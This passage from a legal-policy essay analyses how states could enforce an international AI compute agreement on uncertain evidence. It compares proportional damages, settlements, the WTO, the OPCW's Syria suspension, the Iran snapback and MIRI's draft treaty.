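A court could also deal with repeated breaches by considering them together. Pelled describes an argument by Ariel Porat and Eric Posner that a claimant who can show two separate wrongs, each 40 per cent likely, should win something, because the chance that at least one of them occurred is above 50 per cent. Now suppose the inspectors report three runs in State B, each 64 per cent likely to be a breach. If the three probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one breach occurred is:

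1 − (0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36) = 0.953, or about 95 per cent.

A court that required 90 per cent certainty could then hold that State B had broken the agreement at least once and order it to pay for one run. That would still be a yes-or-no answer, though to a less specific question. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the three reports are independent. If they all rely on the same faulty estimate of how much electricity State B's chips use, they may all be wrong for the same reason, and the three would be little better evidence than one.

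### The reward for weak accusations

A proportional rule would also award damages for accusations that are probably false. A claim for 100 million dollars with a 10 per cent chance of being true would be worth 10 million, so State A would profit from bringing it if the case cost less than that. Lavie warns that his own scheme, which awards partial damages for relatively weak claims, could produce a flood of petty cases. *Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right* defends winner-takes-all awards partly on the ground that they discourage both overuse and underuse of the courts.

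Claimants would be even more tempted to allege large but unlikely harms. Pelled notes that an average is sensitive to extreme possibilities, so a party that expects the court to average the competing accounts has a reason to offer an extreme one. State A might allege that the system from the forbidden run also caused a banking failure that cost it 20 billion dollars. If the judges gave this a 1 per cent chance of being true, it would add 200 million dollars to the award, twice the value of the original claim. A court that asked only what was more likely than not would award nothing for this allegation.

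False evidence would also become more useful. A forged computing log that raises the probability of a breach from 20 to 30 per cent would add 10 million dollars to the award under a proportional rule, but nothing under a threshold rule. Honest evidence would have the same value, and State A would have a reason to keep investigating even when its case was already strong or hopeless. The effect on costs is mixed. *Comparing All-or-Nothing and Proportionate Damages* (2014) finds that the parties spend more in total under the all-or-nothing rule, except in very weak and very strong cases.

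Abramowicz's compromise keeps all-or-nothing verdicts when the probability is quite low or quite high and uses partial awards when the evidence is more evenly balanced. This would remove the reward for making an accusation that is only 10 per cent likely to be true. It would also bring back some of the jumps that Kolber wants to smooth out, and states would argue over whether 64 per cent was still in the middle range.

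### Why states might refuse to consent

A national legislature can impose a new rule on defendants who dislike it, but international courts depend on the consent of states, and many states can withdraw it. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, after the Court decided that it could hear a case Nicaragua had brought against the country. Under a proportional rule, five rivals, each with a claim for 100 million dollars that was only 20 per cent likely to be true, could together win 100 million dollars from a state that would win all five cases today. That total might be right on average, but a government with many rivals would probably withdraw its consent before they could bring such claims.

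Proportional liability might make a court more attractive to other governments. A state facing a large claim on doubtful evidence could prefer a predictable partial loss to a small risk of paying everything. Joshua Davis thinks partial awards are much less troubling when both parties have chosen them, and he proposes a form of arbitration in which the arbitrator would award the average of the possible results at trial, weighted by their likelihood. He expects this to produce the same average error as trials while avoiding the largest mistakes.

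Such an award need not be proportional to the probability of a breach. If a breach is 64 per cent likely, the claim might still have only a 30 per cent chance of persuading a court that demands strong proof, and Davis's arbitrator would then award 30 million dollars rather than 64 million. States A and B would therefore have to tell the arbitrator which court to imagine.

Under Article 38 of the ICJ Statute, states could also agree to let the Court decide a case *ex aequo et bono*, meaning according to what is fair rather than strictly according to law. No states have yet done so, which suggests that governments rarely want to give judges that much freedom.

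### Why a countermeasure cannot be 64 per cent justified

Unlike money, a justification for breaking a treaty cannot be divided into shares. Suppose State A is 64 per cent sure that State B committed the breach, and therefore suspends duty-free entry for only 64 per cent of State B's goods. If State B is innocent, every duty State A charges on those goods still breaks the trade agreement. The smaller suspension would reduce State A's expected liability from about 36 million dollars to about 23 million, but the chance that it was acting unlawfully would still be 36 per cent.

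States could try to write a rule that made the suspension partly lawful. One version would require State A to pay 36 per cent of State B's losses whether or not State B had committed the breach. State A would then owe 36 million for certain, instead of facing a 36 per cent chance of owing 100 million. This might share the risk sensibly, but it would divide only the compensation. A customs officer would still have to know whether to charge the duty, and a trade tribunal would still have to decide whether State A had broken its promise.

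State B would have the same problem in deciding how to respond. It may take countermeasures against the suspension only if the suspension is unlawful. If State A's suspension were 64 per cent justified, State B's retaliation would presumably be 36 per cent justified. Each government would then have partial permission to break its treaties with the other, and neither would know when it had to stop.

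Most remedies other than compensation are just as hard to divide. A court could order State B to destroy 64 of its hundred copies of the trained system, but the remaining 36 would work as well as before. A formal apology for 64 per cent of a breach would not satisfy the injured state.

### Paying without admitting a breach

Governments can already settle a claim for an amount that reflects doubts about it. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ the following year, and the United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction.

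Iran and the United States settled in February 1996, before the Court had ruled on jurisdiction or on whether the attack was unlawful. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at 300,000 dollars for each wage-earning victim and 150,000 for each other victim. It expressed deep regret but did not admit legal responsibility. Iran dropped the case. The payment was part of a 131.8 million dollar settlement that also covered unrelated financial claims.

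Nobody doubted who had fired the missiles, so the uncertainty was mainly about the law and the Court's jurisdiction. It is unclear from the settlement how much, if at all, either side discounted the claim for that uncertainty, but the settlement shows that a state can pay for a death without anyone finding that it committed a wrongful act.

State A and State B could settle a doubt about the facts in the same way. Davis notes that negotiators often start from the expected value of a trial. Suppose both governments think State A has a 30 per cent chance of winning 100 million dollars, and each would spend 5 million on the case. After costs, State A can expect to gain 25 million and State B to lose 35 million. Any payment from State B between those figures leaves both better off than going to court. If State A instead puts its chance at 50 per cent and State B puts it at 20, State A will want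 at least 45 million and State B will offer at most 25 million, so they will not settle.

The standard of proof also affects settlements, because it determines State A's chance of winning. Mark Spottswood, in *Proof Discontinuities and Civil Settlements* (2021), finds that a proportional rule would make settlements modestly more accurate overall, though not in easy cases or those with very high damages. Claims between states often involve very high damages, so a proportional rule might not make their settlements more accurate.

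The size of the discount is visible in the Soviet Union's settlement with Canada. In January 1978 the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability. Which costs Canada could recover was also open to argument, so the payment of about half does not mean that anyone thought Canada had a 50 per cent case. The two governments could settle without resolving that argument.

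Settlements can also be unfair. An innocent State B may still pay 25 million dollars to end the dispute and get its chip suppliers back, and other governments may take the payment as an admission of breach, whatever the settlement says. A powerful State B might refuse to pay anything. State A would normally have to give up its claim, and it could not later use the settlement as proof of a breach.

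But a settlement can include things other than money. State B could let inspectors visit the data centre, or agree to let State A charge duties on certain goods for a year. The duties would be lawful because State B had consented to them, whether or not it had carried out the run.

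## Writing an AI agreement that can act on graded findings

Better drafting could have prevented much of State A's problem. Under Article 55, the Articles do not apply where special rules of international law determine whether a wrongful act exists or what follows from one. The parties to an AI agreement can therefore agree on how much certainty to require, who decides, what the response is and who pays for a mistake.

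### What the parties can change

States often write their own rules on the consequences of a breach, as the International Law Commission observes, and sometimes on how to determine whether one has occurred. The simplest rule for the example case would be a standard of proof. If the agreement required its tribunal to decide what was more likely than not, a 64 per cent finding would be enough.

The parties could also change the test of attribution. The Convention against Torture covers only torture that a public official inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in. The Commission thinks this test is probably narrower than the general rules. An AI agreement could set a wider test than the general rules and treat every large training run in a country as its government's own act. It could also bar the plea of necessity, which lowered the probability of a wrongful act from 64 to 57 per cent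 in the earlier example.

A special rule displaces a general one only if the two are inconsistent or the parties evidently meant to exclude the general rule. In *Neumeister* (1974), the European Court of Human Rights held that a specific right to compensation for unlawful detention did not displace its general power to award compensation. Suppose an AI agreement lets a council cut off State B's chip supplies but does not mention countermeasures. State A could argue that it may still suspend the trade agreement, while State B could argue that the council's procedure is the only one allowed. A sentence in the agreement stating whether countermeasures are still allowed would prevent this dispute.

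The parties cannot authorise each other to violate a peremptory norm, and they cannot impose their special rules on a state that has not joined.

### Retaliation after a ruling

The World Trade Organization's rules give the accused state the most protection. Members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules. A panel has to rule on the complaint, and the losing member gets a reasonable period to comply before the complainant can ask for permission to retaliate. The members grant permission unless they all agree to refuse, so the losing member cannot block it alone. The retaliation may not exceed the trade the complainant is losing.

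Such a system would pose little risk to an innocent State B, but State A would have to wait. A WTO case often takes years, while a forbidden training run might take three months. WTO remedies also generally apply only to the future, so a member that drops an unlawful tariff after losing usually pays nothing for the years the tariff was in force. Under the same rule, State B could finish its run and owe nothing. An AI agreement that copied this model would need much shorter deadlines and a remedy for completed runs, such as deletion of the trained system.

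The members would also have to keep the tribunal working. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new appeals. A WTO member that lost before a panel could then prevent a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body could not hear the case.

### Suspending a member's rights by vote

Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can ask a member state to correct a situation that raises problems about its compliance. If the state does not do so in time, the full membership can suspend its rights under the Convention without waiting for a court to rule. To decide on suspension, the members need to know only whether the state did what the Council asked, which is much easier to establish than who dropped a chemical bomb.

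The case against Syria began with graded findings. In April 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. In July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, among other steps. Syria denied using chemical weapons and did not comply.

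On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's members adopted *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, 85 per cent of the votes were in favour, well above the required two-thirds. Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the organisation. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that this was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997.

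This was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. France, speaking for 46 delegations in a statement published by the OPCW (2021), stressed that Syria could still express itself in the organisation. A mild penalty is easier to justify on "reasonable grounds", because a mistake would do limited harm and the members could reverse the penalty. They restored Syria's rights on 28 November 2025, almost a year after the suspended government fell (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025).

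In the example case, a council could ask State B to shut down the suspect data centre and hand over its logs within ten days. If State B refused, the members could suspend its rights without deciding who had ordered the run. A powerful State B might not care about losing its vote, so the agreement would have to give its members something more valuable to lose, such as access to the other parties' chips.

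### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) made that relief easy to reverse. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

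A permanent member can normally use its veto to protect an ally from sanctions, but here it could use the veto to bring sanctions back, by blocking the resolution that would have kept them lifted. The threshold for triggering this process was also very low, since the notifying state needed only a belief, and the resolution did not require a wrongful act.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025. In the *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), their foreign ministers wrote that they "believe" Iran to be in significant non-performance, based on "clear factual evidence". Most of that evidence came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had reported 8,413 kilograms of enriched uranium in May, about 28 times the agreed limit of 300. Iran had also announced in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, that it would stop performing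 some of its commitments. The E3 had far better evidence than State A has. The resolution's wording would probably have allowed a government that was 64 per cent sure to send the same notice, but none has tried.

On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A later attempt to delay the sanctions also failed, and the UN Secretariat treats them as back in force since 27 September.

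Russia, China and Iran deny that they are. According to Sedehi (2026) in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, one of their arguments is that the E3 had to complete the deal's own disputes procedure before giving notice. That procedure allows up to 15 days each for a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board, and five more for the commission to consider the board's opinion. The E3 had used the same argument against Iran when Iran cut back its own commitments. Sedehi writes that the joint commission never met after the E3 started the procedure in 2020, but the E3's notice refers to a meeting on 26 February 2020. Drafters could avoid such an argument by putting every precondition in a single clause and naming an official to certify that the accuser has met them.

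The disagreement has weakened the sanctions. The committee that supervises them takes decisions only if no member objects, so Russia and China can stop it from naming new targets or examining violations. In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether it could hold a meeting about the committee, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The vote was 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the permanent members remained split. An automatic trigger can formally reimpose sanctions without making other governments apply them.

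### Payment without a wrongful act

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. Launching a satellite is lawful, so the victim does not have to establish a wrongful act. Attribution is also simpler, because the launching states include any state that carries out or procures the launch, or whose territory or facility is used. A country can therefore be liable for damage caused by a private company's rocket launched from its territory.

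Canada relied on this rule in its claim over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, so it did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. The two governments could still argue over the clean-up costs.

An AI agreement could similarly make State B pay for any damage that a system trained on its territory causes in another party, whoever trained it. If such a system disabled State A's hospitals, State A would have to prove only that the system was trained in State B and that it caused the damage. The rule could even cover systems trained within the computing limit, so that liability would not depend on the size of the training run.

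This would not be easy, because engineers can copy and modify an AI system, and the version that attacked the hospitals might have been through several rounds of changes. Someone might also have stolen the system from State B. The parties would have to decide whether the country where the system was trained should still pay in such cases. The rule also would not help State A before the system had hurt anyone.

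| Model | Trigger | Who decides | Response | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | A ruling, then failure to comply | A panel, then the members | Retaliation matching lost trade | Mostly the victim, which has to wait |
| Chemical weapons | Failure to carry out the Council's request | Two-thirds of members voting | Loss of votes and offices | The accused, mildly |
| Snapback | A participant's belief | That participant, unless the Security Council votes to keep relief | UN sanctions | The accused, heavily |
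| Space liability | Damage by a space object | The two states, or a claims commission | Compensation | The launching state, even if it was careful |

### Prohibitions that are easier to prove

The parties can also reduce doubt by changing what they prohibit. In the example case, most of the doubt comes from having to show that the run was State B's own act. If the agreement made each party answerable for every forbidden run on its territory, State A would need to show only that the run took place, and the probability of a breach would rise from 64 to 85 per cent. That would meet a 75 per cent standard but not a 90 per cent one.

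In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held that a state's duty to "ensure" that mining companies follow the rules requires it to make its best efforts, not to succeed every time. If a tribunal read an AI agreement in the same way, State A would also have to show that State B had done too little. On the earlier assumptions, the probability of a breach would then be about 81 per cent. Drafters who want to keep it at 85 per cent should state that a party is in breach if the run occurs, whatever efforts it made. A government with many private data centres would take on a serious risk by agreeing to this.

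An AI agreement could also require states to act once they learn of a serious risk. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The Court added that a state breaches this duty only if genocide then takes place, but an AI agreement could leave out that condition. Suppose inspectors warned State B that there was a 40 per cent chance that a company was preparing a forbidden run, and State B did nothing. State B would be in breach even if the company later abandoned the plan. A tribunal would have to decide only whether the risk was serious and whether State B ignored it. The parties could settle the first question in advance by defining a serious risk as any that the inspectors put above 20 per cent.

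Duties to disclose are even easier to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such duties. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans keeping any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Inspectors who found 5,000 of them in an unmonitored hall would have found a breach, whatever the chips were computing.

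A duty to admit inspectors produces the clearest evidence. If State B must open a site within 24 hours and its guards turn the inspectors away, hardly anyone will doubt that it broke that duty. The refusal is also stronger evidence about the run than silence was. In the earlier example, an innocent State B would have refused to answer questions half the time, so its refusal raised the probability that the run was a breach only to 68 per cent. Suppose that, because of a penalty for refusing inspectors, an innocent State B would turn them away only 2 per cent of the time, while a guilty one would still do so 60 per cent of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability to 98 per cent.

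An agreement could go further and presume that a state that refuses to cooperate has committed the underlying violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention this possibility and compare it with practice in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption would be harsh on an innocent government protecting military secrets, so the agreement should at least let that government prove its innocence in another way.

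| What the agreement requires of State B | What State A must show | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Not to carry out a forbidden run | A run, and that it was State B's act | 64% |
| To make reasonable efforts to prevent one | A run, and that State B carried it out or did too little to stop it | 81% |
| To answer for any run on its territory | A run | 85% |
| To admit inspectors | A refusal | Close to 100%, if State B openly refuses |

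Breaches that are easier to prove usually justify a milder response. Turning away inspectors is less serious than carrying out a forbidden run, and a countermeasure would have to be proportionate to the lesser wrong. The agreement could, however, provide that chip deliveries to State B stop until it lets the inspectors in. An innocent State B could end this penalty the same day by admitting them, while a guilty one would have to choose between losing the chips and revealing the run.

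### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the dispute articles in MIRI's draft, a party that suspects a violation first notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can turn to an Executive Council. If the Council "determines there was a violation", it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

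The Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and it can order a challenge inspection only by consensus. Either state could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. Some organisations solve this problem by not counting the accused state, as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe did when it suspended Yugoslavia in 1992. On a council of two, however, that would leave the accuser to decide alone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15 members that approves inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto. This would make it possible to inspect the most powerful states, but it would also make them less likely to join.

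Protective Actions have a much lower threshold than extra monitoring, which the Council can order only after a yes-or-no determination. Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, any party may take Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing artificial superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies a party should first try measures such as sanctions. The Council reviews each action, but the article requires neither its approval nor a yes-or-no determination beforehand.

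Scher and colleagues accept this because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. In terms of the earlier formula, the gain from stopping a real project would be enormous. If it were 99 times the loss from a mistaken strike, acting would pay above a probability of:

*L* / (99*L* + *L*) = 1%.

At that threshold, 99 of every 100 targets could be innocent. The calculation also depends on a mistaken strike doing limited harm. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war, which would make *L* enormous too and the threshold much higher.

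The draft's legal basis is also doubtful. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if "an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is hard to describe as an armed attack. The Charter's ban on force overrides conflicting treaties, and many lawyers regard its core as peremptory. Parties might consent in advance to some action on their own territory, though how far they can consent to force is disputed. A state outside the agreement would not have consented, so a military strike on it would normally need a real case of self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation, however credible the evidence.

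Article XII does not provide compensation for an innocent state either, though the general rules on reparation might. But under the draft, parties are also asked not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocative, and a state that carried out a mistaken strike could argue that this provision excludes the general rules.

### Graduated responses to ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues concentrate on the period between the first suspicion and a determination. In an appendix to their study of how to verify AI agreements, they list increasingly severe responses. Inspectors can first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely, and then use methods that the agreement would not normally allow, such as reading the suspect's code.

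Ordinary checks may leave doubts by design, so more intrusive methods may be necessary. To protect secrets, a test might report only whether a data centre complied. A more detailed result could clear up an anomaly but might also reveal valuable algorithms or training data.

In extreme cases inspectors could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate. This precautionary pause suits the example case, because it does not matter for this purpose who ordered the run. Suppose a pause costs State B 20 million dollars, and the agreement has a common fund that repays State B if inspectors find no forbidden run. At 85 per cent, the fund's expected cost is:

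0.15 × 20 million = 3 million dollars.

The parties would share the cost of the error, and State B would have less reason to resist. The pause would not stop a run in a data centre that the inspectors did not know about.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* requires chips to stay off if its inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work. This would give chip owners a strong reason to make their chips easy to inspect, but an innocent operator might lose its business because the inspectors' tools were not good enough.

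The last response on the list is a partial penalty, or one that the enforcing states apply only with some probability. Baker and colleagues suggest it to deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a significant one. Such a penalty would create some of the same problems as proportional awards. A countermeasure cannot be 64 per cent justified, but the agreement could avoid that difficulty. Suppose the other parties promise to license 100,000 chips a year to State B, reduced in proportion to the probability of a breach that the inspectors report. At 64 per cent, State B would receive 36,000. The other parties would not be breaking their promise, even if State B were innocent, because it never had an unconditional right to the rest.

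The diplomatic texts of 2026, such as the Paris Call, are far from this level of detail.

### Abuse, politics and refusal to join

A low trigger is easy to abuse. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the Iran snapback two years after leaving the deal. The attempt failed because most members of the Security Council held that the United States was no longer a participant. In an AI agreement, rivals could use false alarms to slow each other down. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If an agreement kept that limit and required a five-day pause for each inspection, a state's accusers could shut down some of its data centres for up to 100 days a year.

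The parties could discourage this by making the accuser pay for the pause if inspectors find nothing, or by requiring the inspectors to confirm a minimum probability first. Making the accuser pay in full might deter honest accusers too. At 85 per cent, State A would face an expected cost of 3 million dollars for requesting a pause. A poor state might not be able to afford that, though a rich one could ignore it.

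Requiring a vote makes abuse harder but lets alliances influence the result. After the vote on Syria, the Russian Federation (2021) called it "truly a black day" in the OPCW's history. Governments that thought the evidence strong may have abstained to protect their relations with Moscow, and others may have voted yes without reading it. The agreement could have inspectors report the probability and members decide only on the response, or it could set the response to each level of probability in advance. But the second method would shift political pressure onto the inspectors. If chip deliveries stopped at 60 per cent, State B would lobby hard for a finding of 58 per cent. An independent panel could review the inspectors' methods, and reducing deliveries in small steps would make a few percentage points matter less.

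The more an agreement lets its members act on uncertain findings, the fewer states may want to join. The United States and China would be reluctant to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into their data centres. Smaller states might object to MIRI's council of two, particularly because all the inspectors' information would go to Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose to build up to it in stages.

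The parties could offer inducements to join, such as reserving chip exports for members, or let states accept the milder duties first. A state might agree to declare its data centres and answer questions years before it would accept a snapback. The agreement would then be weaker, but a stricter one would be of little use against a state that stayed out. If State B never joined, State A would have no breach of the agreement to respond to, even if it were completely certain that State B had exceeded the limit.
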